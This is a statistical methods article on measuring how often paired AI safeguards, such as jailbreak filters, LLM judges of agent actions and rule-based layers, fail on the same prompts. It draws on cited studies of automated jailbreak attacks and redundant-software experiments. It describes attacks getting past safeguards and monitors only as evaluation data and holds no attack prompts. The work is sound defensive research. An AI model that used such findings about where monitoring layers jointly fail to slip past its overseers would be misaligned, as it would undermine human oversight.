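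A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Kohli resampled 1,000 items 10,000 times and estimated that a nine-judge panel had 2.18 effective votes, with an interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli notes that this narrow interval applies only to those nine judges on that dataset.

The bootstrap also works badly for rare events. If a test has no joint failures, every resample has none either, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The textbook interval based on the normal curve does the same. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests where the true value was known and found that both methods gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a proportion. The table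 uses the Wilson interval for the joint failure rate. With no joint failures in 50 prompts, that interval would run from 0% to about 7%.

### Two tests that answer different questions

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least as extreme as the observed 14 prompts if the failures were independent. It keeps the totals fixed, with Llama failing on 25 of the 50 prompts and Gemma on 18. Under independence, Gemma's failures are equally likely to fall on any 18 prompts, so the expected overlap is 9. An overlap of 14 or more occurs in only 0.36% of the possible arrangements. An overlap of 4 or fewer is equally rare, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.007. This is strong evidence against independence, although the size of the correlation remains uncertain.

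Klein and colleagues use a simulation for the same purpose. They generate many pairs of independent classifiers, drawing each classifier's accuracy from the range consistent with the data, and count how often the simulated kappa is at least as far from zero as the observed kappa.

McNemar's test is also common in comparisons of two models, but it tests whether their failure rates differ rather than whether they fail independently. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one model failed. Llama alone failed on 11 prompts and Gemma alone on 4. If the models were equally likely to fail alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the test doesn't clearly show that Gemma fails less often.

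McNemar's test gives no information about independence, because it leaves out the 35 prompts on which both models passed or both failed. If both had failed on only 1 of those prompts instead of 14, phi would have been −0.03 instead of 0.42, but McNemar's p-value would still have been 0.12.

### How many prompts are enough

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. With 50 prompts, the June phi has a margin of about ±0.25. At the same failure rates and correlation, a margin of ±0.1 takes about 300 prompts, and ±0.05 takes about 1,200.

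These figures agree with what others have found. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested pairs of safeguards on 100 harmful requests, and their bootstrap intervals for phi had a median width of 0.34. The June formula gives a width of 0.35 for 100 prompts. Klein and colleagues found that the interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and as a rule of thumb they suggest at least 1,000 trials. They also advise making the test hard enough that each classifier is right about 75% of the time, and no more than 90%.

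A developer can plan a test by simulating it with a simple model from Klein and colleagues, in which one classifier copies the other's result on a fixed share of trials and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. When the copied classifier fails exactly half the time, as Llama did, kappa equals the share of copied results. The June counts therefore look as if Gemma had copied Llama's result on 40% of prompts and failed independently on 27% of the rest. Nothing suggests that Gemma copied Llama, but a developer can generate a few thousand artificial tests from these rates to see how much phi or kappa would vary at any planned sample size.

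Estimates are less precise when failures are rare. If two validators each miss 5% of jailbreaks and their phi is 0.4, estimating phi with a margin of ±0.1 takes about 1,600 prompts, five times as many as for the June pair. The joint failure rate is even harder to estimate precisely, because a test with 1,200 prompts should produce only 3 joint failures if the two validators are independent.

Suppose the test produces exactly 3 joint failures. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate then runs from about 0.05% to 0.73%. The pair could be letting through anywhere from a fifth as many jailbreaks as independence predicts to nearly three times as many, even though the range for phi looks narrow, at −0.04 to 0.10. To estimate the joint rate to within a fifth of its value, the developer needs about 100 joint failures, which means about 38,000 prompts.

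The developer can run the cheaper validator on the full set of prompts and the more expensive one only on the roughly 1,900 that the cheaper one missed, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate the more expensive validator's overall miss rate.

Rare joint failures caused two problems for Yang. Two of his combinations of layers each had only two joint misses among 560 harmful actions. About 14% of the bootstrap resamples included neither miss, which left the number of multiplication-equivalent layers undefined. On his easiest set, the rules and the judges had no joint misses, but the rules had missed only 8 of the 129 actions. A judge that missed 30% of the actions the rules missed would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

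### Prompts that share a template

All of these calculations treat the prompts as separate observations. In a comment on the June post, HARD IN SOFT OUT describes the script as a set of predefined vulnerability templates. If five prompts use the same role-play frame with different requests inserted, a model that fails on one may well fail on all five, so testing all five provides little more information than testing one.

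*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score varied between draws of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval had the same width in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

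Kish's formula for the effective number of validators also describes this loss, with prompts in place of validators. Survey statisticians call its denominator the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally informative. This ranges from one per template when ρ is 1 to the full number of prompts when ρ is 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a corrected standard error for averages that ranges between the same two extremes.

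In Qiu's maths problems, ρ was about 0.74. Suppose the June prompts came from 10 templates with five prompts each, and prompts from the same template were as alike as those problems. The design effect would be about 4, making the 50 prompts equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The interval for phi would double in width, running from about −0.07 to 0.90, and would no longer exclude independence. But ρ can also be small. Qiu found a typical value of about 0.04 among software tasks grouped by code repository, which would make the 50 prompts equivalent to about 44 independent ones.

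The usual remedy is to resample whole templates. The developer draws templates at random with replacement, takes every prompt from each one, and recalculates phi. In Qiu's tests, the resulting intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The method can't be used with a single template. When a developer can't add templates, Qiu estimates ρ from other test results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the basic accuracy score. Qiu tested this adjustment on scores, not on correlations between two models, so a developer who applies it to phi should estimate ρ for phi rather than just for the failure rates.

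Prompts can be related in more than one way. Qiu first separated pilot data from test data by template within each difficulty level, then found that between 28 and 37 of the original maths questions appeared in both sets. This happened because one question had produced templates at several levels. Jailbreak sets often repeat the same harmful request in several disguises too. Resampling by disguise doesn't account for the shared requests, so the developer should also resample by request and report the wider interval.

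Repeated attempts at the same prompt give the most closely related results of all. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated attempts at the same task, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling tasks instead of attempts. At that correlation, running 50 prompts five times each gives 250 results but only about as much information as 86 independent ones. At a temperature of 0, when most answers repeat, the extra runs would add even less.

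### A missing correlation is not independence

A test that finds no significant correlation doesn't show that the validators are independent, because small tests often miss real correlations. If the true phi were 0.2, a test with 50 prompts would fail to find a significant correlation about 70% of the time. A measured phi of 0.10 on 50 prompts isn't significant, but its interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.37, so the validators could be independent or correlated nearly as strongly as in the June estimate.

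To support a claim of independence, the developer needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a range around independence within which any dependence would be too small to matter. The developer then calculates a 90% confidence interval from the data and checks whether all of it lies inside that range. The level is 90% because this check is equivalent to two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, each at the 5% significance level.

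Suppose the validators pass only if the confidence interval for phi fits between −0.1 and 0.1. Even if the measured phi were exactly 0, passing would require more than about 270 prompts. For an 80% chance of passing when the validators are independent, the developer needs about 860 prompts.

Yang tried to show that his rule-based layer failed independently of each of four language-model judges, and recorded two ranges in advance. The main one allowed an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed when "review" counted as a catch:

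| Rules paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Claude Opus (two versions) | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 to 1.35 |

The first three pairs had too little data for any result to pass. Their intervals would have been wider than the range even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. The pair with Sonnet 5 had enough data, but its interval extended below 0.5, so the two layers might fail together less often than independence predicts. When "review" counted as a miss, this pair's interval narrowed to between 0.51 and 1.59, and it passed with a p-value of 0.046. But testing four pairs increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. Yang had planned to allow for this with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and raised this one to 0.184.

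The second range was a phi between −0.30 and 0.30. All four rule pairs fell within it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. Yang had written beforehand that a range clearly dependent judges could pass would not count as evidence of independence, so he rejected it. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 could not have exceeded the upper limit, because GPT-5.5 missed so few actions that the pair's phi could be at most 0.27. Yang concluded that he had detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but had not established independence.

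Yang wrote the plan after analysing an earlier collection of verdicts, so it was less independent of the data than a pre-registration usually is. One of the four pairs already had an odds ratio of 2.19, just outside the main range, but he kept the range, so he probably did not choose it to produce a pass.

A fixed range of acceptable phi values is a poor choice when failures are rare. If each validator misses 5% of jailbreaks, even a phi of 0.1 nearly triples the joint failure rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%. Developers usually need to know that the pair lets through few enough jailbreaks. They can test this directly by setting a maximum joint failure rate and checking whether the upper limit of the confidence interval for the joint failure rate is below it. If a test of 1,200 separate prompts has no joint failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.25%. This would support using the pair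 on similar prompts, whether or not the validators are independent.

### Wrong labels can lower phi or raise it

More prompts reduce sampling error but don't correct wrong labels. Suppose a grader mislabels a random 10% of each model's responses in the June test, with errors independent between the models. Because a wrong label swaps success and failure, errors in one model's labels multiply the covariance between the two models' failures by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Errors in both models' labels multiply it by 0.8 × 0.8, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.064. Gemma's apparent failure rate also rises from 36% to 38.8%. A true phi of 0.417 would then appear as about 0.26, which would fall just short of significance with 50 prompts.

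Label errors that affect both models on the same prompts can instead raise phi. Suppose two validators fail independently, each on 20% of prompts, but the grader misreads one style of prompt and marks both as failing on a random 10% of the test. Each failure rate rises to 28% and the joint rate to 13.6%, which gives a phi of 0.29 when the true value is 0. The same error would raise the June phi from 0.42 to 0.48.

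Because the two kinds of error work in opposite directions, a developer can't assume that a noisy grader makes the measured phi conservative. Repeated grading shows how much of the error is random, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader, a language model running at temperature 0, gave a different label on 4.7% of repeated calls with identical input. They reduced this noise by grading each distinct response five times, taking the majority label, and giving identical responses the same label.

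### Repeating the whole test

A stricter check is to run the test twice on the same system and calculate phi between the two columns of results. This phi is the system's test-retest reliability, or repeat-run correlation, and would be 1 if every result repeated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly repeated runs correlate for an automated jailbreak search against an undefended model, Vicuna-7B. They ran the search three times on the same 100 harmful requests, with a different random start each time. The three pairs of runs had phi values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. Even with no safeguard present, the results of two runs of the same attack on the same model were strongly correlated, though far from identical.

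They then graded the same responses twice to measure how much of the variation came from the grader. The average phi between the two gradings was 0.926, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack. Replacing the grader's labels with a human annotator's on the responses the annotator had checked changed the repeat-run figure only slightly, to 0.594.

This gives a baseline for comparing pairs of safeguards under the same kind of attack. Excluding a guard model that blocked almost everything, the phi values for pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three repeat-run estimates differed by up to 0.094. The study therefore can't show that the failures of any two safeguards were more correlated than the results of two runs of the attack without safeguards. This doesn't mean that the safeguards failed independently, because the correlations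 were still well above zero.

Two runs are too few for a reliable baseline. On Llama-2, where the attack worked on only about 15 of the 100 requests, the phi between the first two runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run had a phi of only 0.237 and 0.171 with the first two. This lowered the mean phi between runs to 0.304, which eight pairs of safeguards exceeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that the comparison was too unstable to interpret.

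Repeat runs usually agree more closely when the prompts are fixed than when a search chooses new prompts each time. They can still differ, even at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely word at every step. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts unchanged at this setting, and 6.3% of the responses changed. Small differences in how the computer grouped the prompts changed which of two almost equally likely words the model picked, and the responses diverged from there.

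### Correcting for unreliable results

If random noise lowers the correlation between two columns, a developer can estimate what it would be without the noise. The standard method is Spearman's correction for attenuation, which divides the measured phi by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

corrected phi = phi / √(rA × rB)

Here, rA and rB are the repeat-run correlations of the two validators. If both were 0.9, the June phi of 0.417 would become 0.46.

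The correction can produce a phi above 1, which is impossible. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a phi of 0.532 between a filter that checks how predictable a prompt's wording is and a safeguard that votes over altered copies of the prompt. The filter's reliability was 0.576 and the safeguard's was 0.421, which gives a corrected phi of 1.08. Eight of the 21 pairs had corrected values above 1.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so these values show that the inputs to the formula were too imprecise or that its assumptions didn't hold. All three inputs have sampling errors, and dividing by a small, uncertain reliability magnifies them. The formula also assumes that the noise in one column is unrelated to the noise in the other. This assumption fails if the grader makes the same mistakes about both safeguards, or if a lucky starting prompt helps the attack on both. Capping the values at 1 would have made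 a failed correction look like perfect dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead left them unchanged, marked them as inadmissible, and took them as a sign that the measured correlations were already as high as the reliabilities allowed.

The right correction also depends on the source of the noise. If a validator's verdict on the same prompt changes between calls, it will do so in deployment too. That randomness can help the pair, since one validator may happen to catch what the other misses, and the uncorrected phi already includes its effect on the joint failure rate. A wrong label exists only in the test, so it makes sense to remove its effect. To do this, the developer should use the correlation between two gradings of the same responses instead of the repeat-run correlation. With Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure of 0.926 for both models, the June phi would rise only to 0.45, and the correction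 would not remove the effect of mistakes that the grader repeats.

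## Separating shared weaknesses from prompts that are hard for everyone

Two validators' failures can have a sizeable phi even if only the difficulty of the prompts links them. Suppose a developer tests validators A and B on 1,000 jailbreaks. Each validator misses 80% of the 500 hard jailbreaks and 20% of the 500 easy ones. Within each group, the validators fail independently.

| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch | Phi |
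|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard prompts | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 500 easy prompts | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 | 0.36 |

Each validator misses half of all prompts, so we would expect 250 joint misses if they failed independently, but there are 340. The beyond-chance co-failure is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, and phi is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, not far below the June pair's 0.42. If A misses a prompt, that prompt is probably one of the hard ones, so B's chance of missing it rises from 50% to 68%.

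Two models with the same gap in their training could produce the same bottom row. The developer needs more information about the prompts to distinguish such a shared weakness from prompts that most validators would get wrong.

### Why varying difficulty correlates failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much correlation between failures comes solely from some inputs being harder than others. They studied programs that different people write from one specification, but the argument applies equally to validators. Suppose θ(x) is the share of all the validators a developer might have chosen that miss prompt x. If θ(x) is 0.8, four in five of those validators miss the prompt.

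Now choose two validators at random, independently of each other. The chance that both miss prompt x is θ(x) × θ(x). The joint failure rate over the whole test is the average of θ² across the prompts. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the failure rates, and the second is the amount by which joint failure exceeds chance. In the example, θ has a mean of 0.5 and is always 0.3 above or below it. Its variance is therefore 0.3² = 0.09, and the joint rate is 0.5² + 0.09 = 0.34.

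A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every prompt. Eckhardt and Lee conclude that independently chosen versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. This holds even when failure rates are low. If every validator fails on the same 1% of prompts and none fails on the rest, both validators in any pair fail together on 1% of prompts, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 0.01%.

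The formula describes the average over many randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also defines difficulty relative to the available validators. If every candidate is a language model trained on the same public text, a gap in that text raises θ for the affected prompts, and the formula counts this shared weakness as difficulty.

### Validators that find different prompts hard

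Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Suppose A is a language-model judge and B is a set of pattern-matching rules. Each method has its own difficulty for each prompt, θA and θB, and the same reasoning gives:

joint failure rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

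A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the judge misses 80% of encoded requests and 20% of role-play ones, and the rules do the reverse. In a test with equal numbers of the two types, each validator misses half the prompts, but the joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both types. That is below the 0.25 that independence would predict from the overall miss rates, and phi is −0.36.

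*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even if the covariance is positive, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. For two methods with the same mean and spread of difficulty, the covariance is greatest when every prompt is equally hard for both, and it then equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends a model of hardware redundancy and reaches a similar conclusion, that a system whose components are deliberately made different can in theory be more reliable than one whose components fail independently.

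### Knight and Leveson's programs

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson soon provided some, using 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. In the million-input test, the researchers compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs. At least three programs failed on 704 of these,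 and eight failed on two of them.

Individual pairs differed greatly, as they can in Eckhardt and Lee's model. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their separate rates, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Another pair from the two universities failed together on 15 inputs, compared with 11 expected under independence.

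The faults in the code were poor predictors of which programs would fail together. Four programs shared an angle-comparison mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in very different parts of the programs. Some inputs led several programs into calculations that were easy to get wrong, and the programmers got them wrong in different ways. Two validators could likewise miss the same jailbreak for different reasons.

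The reply answered several years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the multi-version method at UCLA, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were small, that students had written them as classwork, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, which failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The average was 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment that found few identical faults, but its published results didn't include a test of whether failures coincided.

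The criticism about scale is partly fair, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. No data supported the claim that better methods would restore independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence.

Redundancy still helped Knight and Leveson's programs. A majority vote of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that engineers can't assume independence and must assess the actual dependence, which they say is hard to do.

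### Four ways to adjust for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to stratify, which means dividing the prompts into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate two-by-two table for each. The groups can be types of prompt, such as role-play and encoded requests, if difficulty varies mainly between types. In the 80/20 example, phi is 0 in both groups, so difficulty explains the whole correlation. In a real test, prompts within a group still vary in difficulty, which leaves some correlation. Finer groups reduce this problem but contain fewer prompts, so each phi is less precise.

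The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the groups into one figure. For each group, the developer multiplies the number of prompts that both validators missed by the number that both caught, and divides by the size of the group. The sum of these values goes on top. The bottom is the same sum with "only A missed" times "only B missed". In the example:

(320 × 20/500 + 20 × 320/500) / (80 × 80/500 + 80 × 80/500) = 25.6/25.6 = 1

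After stratification the failures look independent, whereas the pooled table gives an odds ratio of 4.5.

Yang used this method to check whether combining three test sets had created the correlations in his study of agent actions. With "review" counted as a catch, the odds ratio for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 48 to 43, so differences between the sets explained little of their correlation. For the rules and Sonnet 5, stratifying raised the odds ratio from 0.72 to 1.74. Because the rules missed over half the harmful actions in the outside set and Sonnet missed very few, pooling the sets offset any positive association within them, much as in Littlewood and Miller's model. None of the stratified odds ratios for the rules and a judge differed significantly from 1, so this is only an illustration.

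A single combined odds ratio makes sense only if the ratio is similar in every group. The Breslow–Day test checks this, and one of Yang's ten pairs failed it. That pair included Opus, the judge whose mix of versions differed between the sets.

If each prompt has a difficulty score instead of a group, the developer can calculate a partial phi, which removes the part of the correlation that follows the score in a straight line:

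partial phi = (phi − rA × rB) / √((1 − rA²) × (1 − rB²))

rA and rB are the correlations of validator A's and validator B's failures with the score. In the example, the score is 1 for hard prompts and 0 for easy ones, and its correlation with each validator's failures is 0.6. The numerator is therefore 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.

The fourth method estimates difficulty from the results. In a random-effects model, the log-odds of a miss are the sum of a constant for the validator and a value for the prompt. The prompt values follow a bell curve whose width the model estimates. The developer then calculates the phi expected if the two validators shared only the prompt values, and compares it with the observed phi.

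This method needs results from more than two validators, or repeated runs. With one result each from A and B, the model has three adjustable numbers (two constants and the width of the curve). The four counts also contain only three free numbers, because they must add up to the size of the test. The model can therefore fit almost any positive correlation exactly, and will attribute all of it to difficulty. This method therefore can't separate difficulty from shared weakness in the June counts.

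### What makes a good difficulty score

The difficulty score must not use results from the pair under test. Suppose a developer scores each prompt by how many of A and B missed it, and each validator missed at least one prompt that the other did not. In the group with a score of 1, exactly one validator missed each prompt, so phi is −1. In the groups with scores of 0 and 2, both validators always have the same result, so phi is undefined. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio across the groups is always 0, so every such pair looks perfectly complementary.

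To avoid this, Yang scored each action by the share of the other layers that missed it. A score based on only a few validators is noisy, so it removes too little of the effect of difficulty. The table shows this kind of score for the 80/20 example, where difficulty explains everything. Each prompt's score is the number of other validators of the same kind that missed it.

| Other validators in the score | Partial phi | Apparent share due to difficulty |
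|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Difficulty known exactly | 0 | 100% |

With two other validators, a developer would attribute more than half of the correlation to a shared weakness that doesn't exist.

Adjusting phi with a difficulty score can also remove the weakness that A and B share. If the other validators are language models with the same weakness, they will miss the same prompts, and the score will count those prompts as hard.

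### What three studies found

Three recent studies estimated the share of dependence that comes from difficulty, with very different results.

| Study | Difficulty score | What the share is a share of | Share due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Attack's success with no safeguard | Mean phi | 71% (34% on a second target) |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Random effect for each request | Mean phi | 83% |
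| Yang | Misses by the other two judges | Beyond-chance co-failure | 53.9% or 61.8% |
| Yang | Misses by the other two judges and the rules | Beyond-chance co-failure | 31.8% or 48.1% |
| Kohli | Disagreement among human annotators | Shortfall in the panel's accuracy | 6.8% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their automated attack separately against each safeguard, so each row in their data is a harmful request rather than a fixed prompt. A joint failure means that the attack got past both safeguards on the same request, possibly with different prompts. Across the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the mean phi was 0.585. Adjusting for how often the attack succeeded on the undefended model reduced it by 71%, to 0.171. A random-effects model predicted a phi of 0.487 from difficulty alone, which is 83% of the observed value.

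These high shares partly reflect how little most of the safeguards did. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, four let nearly all the prompts through to the model unchanged. Comparing two of these four is close to comparing two attacks on the bare model that share little besides the request. Pairs that included the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, had a phi that was on average 0.089 lower than difficulty alone predicted.

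The share fell to 34% on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, and to 48% when a language model wrote the attacks against the original target. Alotaibi and Ahmed take this as a sign that the share depends on the test conditions. Noisier scores probably also contributed to the drop. They scored each request from three runs of the attack, and the correlation between runs was about 0.3 in both of these tests, compared with 0.62 in the main one. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, this lowers the reliability of the score from about 0.83 to below 0.6.

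Yang's result depended on which layers contributed to the difficulty score. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the judge pairs' beyond-chance co-failure if "review" counted as a catch, and 61.8% if it counted as a miss. Adding the rules to the score cut these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%. The prompts that the rules miss reveal little about which ones a language-model judge finds hard, so adding the rules doesn't make the score more precise, as an extra layer normally would. Yang concluded that the data can't determine how much of the co-failure difficulty explains, and that any co-failure left after adjusting for difficulty is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

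Kohli asked nine language-model judges to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated items as harder when those people disagreed more. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their error rates at each of three difficulty levels but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three.

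This figure isn't comparable with the others because it is a share of lost accuracy, not of phi. For a closer comparison, Kohli's mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060 when he shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps only the correlation due to difficulty. Difficulty therefore explains about 15% of phi, so the choice of measure accounts for only a small part of the gap between Kohli's result and the others.

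Most of the gap probably comes from whether each study measured difficulty for people or for language models. The two don't always struggle with the same items. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, and in about half of those cases the main error was seeing a contradiction that wasn't there. If language models share a habit that people don't have, adjusting for difficulty with a score based on people leaves the habit's effect in the correlation, while a score based on other language models would remove much of it. Kohli's low share and Yang's higher one could therefore both be correct for the same set of judges.

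The share that difficulty explains also depends on how much difficulty varies across the test prompts. If every prompt were about equally hard, difficulty would explain almost nothing, even for the same pair of validators. A reported share is meaningful only alongside the score, the measure of dependence and the prompts used to calculate it.

A developer who suspects a particular shared weakness can test for it directly instead of inferring it from joint failures that difficulty doesn't explain. A direct test checks a specific explanation that the developer can act on. Yang marked 65 harmful actions that hid a command, for example by encoding it, and found that both judges in a pair missed these less often than other actions of similar difficulty. A broader category of 126 disguised actions gave the same result. The hidden commands produced at most three joint misses for any pair, so this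 result rules out only a strong effect.

### When the adjusted figure matters

A developer deciding whether to deploy a pair needs the unadjusted joint failure rate. Knight and Leveson took this view of their programs, writing that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". In the 80/20 example, 34% of the jailbreaks get past both validators even though the adjusted phi is 0. Describing the pair as "independent after adjustment" could lead readers to multiply the failure rates and expect 25%.

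Stratifying is still useful to this developer, because live traffic may contain a different mix of prompts. If only 10% of real jailbreaks were hard, the same two validators would let through 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 4% = 10% of them, and phi would be 0.17. The rates within each group would still apply, but the test's overall joint rate of 34% and phi of 0.36 would not.

A developer can use the adjustment to estimate how many joint misses replacing a validator could prevent. Suppose a real pair has the same failure rates as in the example but 400 joint misses out of 1,000. The failure rates alone account for 250, and the variation in difficulty accounts for another 90. The remaining 60 suggest that A and B share a weakness that prompt difficulty doesn't explain. Replacing B with a validator that does equally well on each group but doesn't share that weakness with A should reduce the joint misses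 to about 340.

To get below 340, the replacement must either miss fewer of the hard prompts or fail mostly on different prompts. A validator with B's strengths and weaknesses reversed would reduce the total to 160, even though its overall failure rate would be no lower than B's. So a replacement may still help when the adjusted phi is near 0. If the difficulty score came from other language models, a phi near 0 shows only that another language model of similar ability probably won't help much. Rules, a classifier trained on different data or a human reviewer might catch prompts scored as hard.

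Unexplained joint failures are also weaker evidence of a shared weakness than they look, since a noisy score or wrong labels can produce them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the partial phi ranged from 0.002 for one pair to 0.268 for two detectors that read different layers of the same model. That ranking is plausible, but the margins of error overlapped, and they concluded that they couldn't tell from their test which safeguards were near-substitutes. The partial phi can help a developer decide which kinds of replacement to try. To choose between candidates, the developer can count how many of the prompts that A misses each one catches, then check its false alarms on harmless prompts.

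## What has been found for real pairs of validators

In studies from 2026, pairs of language models had an average phi of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the June pair's 0.42 is ordinary. In most of these studies, the models judged agent actions, the logical relation between two sentences, product listings or the quality of answers, rather than jailbreaks. A developer can use the published values to recognise an unusual result, but not as a substitute for testing the actual pair.

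### Rules and language models judging agent actions

Yang's October 2026 study comes closest to a stack that a company might deploy. The validators judged proposed agent actions, such as commands that would destroy data or expose a password. The study used no jailbreak prompts, and no attacker adapted the actions to the validators. The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, which Yang also developed. The four main judges were GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus (a mix of two versions).

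Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%) when "review" counted as a catch. They missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected if they had failed independently. The rules were less accurate than either judge, missing 75 actions, but the rules and Opus missed only 7 of the same actions, close to the 8 expected under independence. A developer who already ran Opus could have cut the misses from 59 to 29 by adding Haiku, or to 7 by adding the rules.

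The other pairs followed the same pattern under both scoring rules.

| | Two judges (6 pairs) | Rules and one judge (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi, "review" counted as a miss | 0.33 to 0.60 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| n_mult, "review" counted as a miss | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Phi, "review" counted as a catch | 0.15 to 0.60 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| n_mult, "review" counted as a catch | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.80 to 2.13 |

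Correlations were statistically significant for all six pairs of judges under both scoring methods, but not for any pair that included the rules. Even so, Yang's equivalence tests did not establish that the rules and the judges were independent.

The rules were also a better addition than GPT-5.5 to a stack of three Claude judges. With "review" counted as a miss, 32 harmful actions got past all three judges. GPT-5.5 would have stopped 13 of these, and the rules would have stopped 28, although GPT-5.5 missed fewer harmful actions on its own (9.8%, compared with 13.9% for the rules). Even the crude blocklist, which missed 86% of harmful actions, caught two or three that had got past each group of three judges.

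When Yang collected verdicts again from fixed versions of the Claude models, the judges' miss rates changed, but phi was still higher for pairs of judges than for the rules paired with a judge. With "review" counted as a miss, it was still between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges and between −0.05 and 0.04 for the rules and a judge.

### A judge from another vendor

Pairing a Claude judge with GPT-5.5, a model from a second vendor, at first appeared to help slightly. With "review" counted as a miss, these pairs had an n_mult of 1.34 to 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. But GPT-5.5's verdicts were collected earlier, in batches of 90 cases, with no record of the model version or settings. That difference in procedure could explain the small gain.

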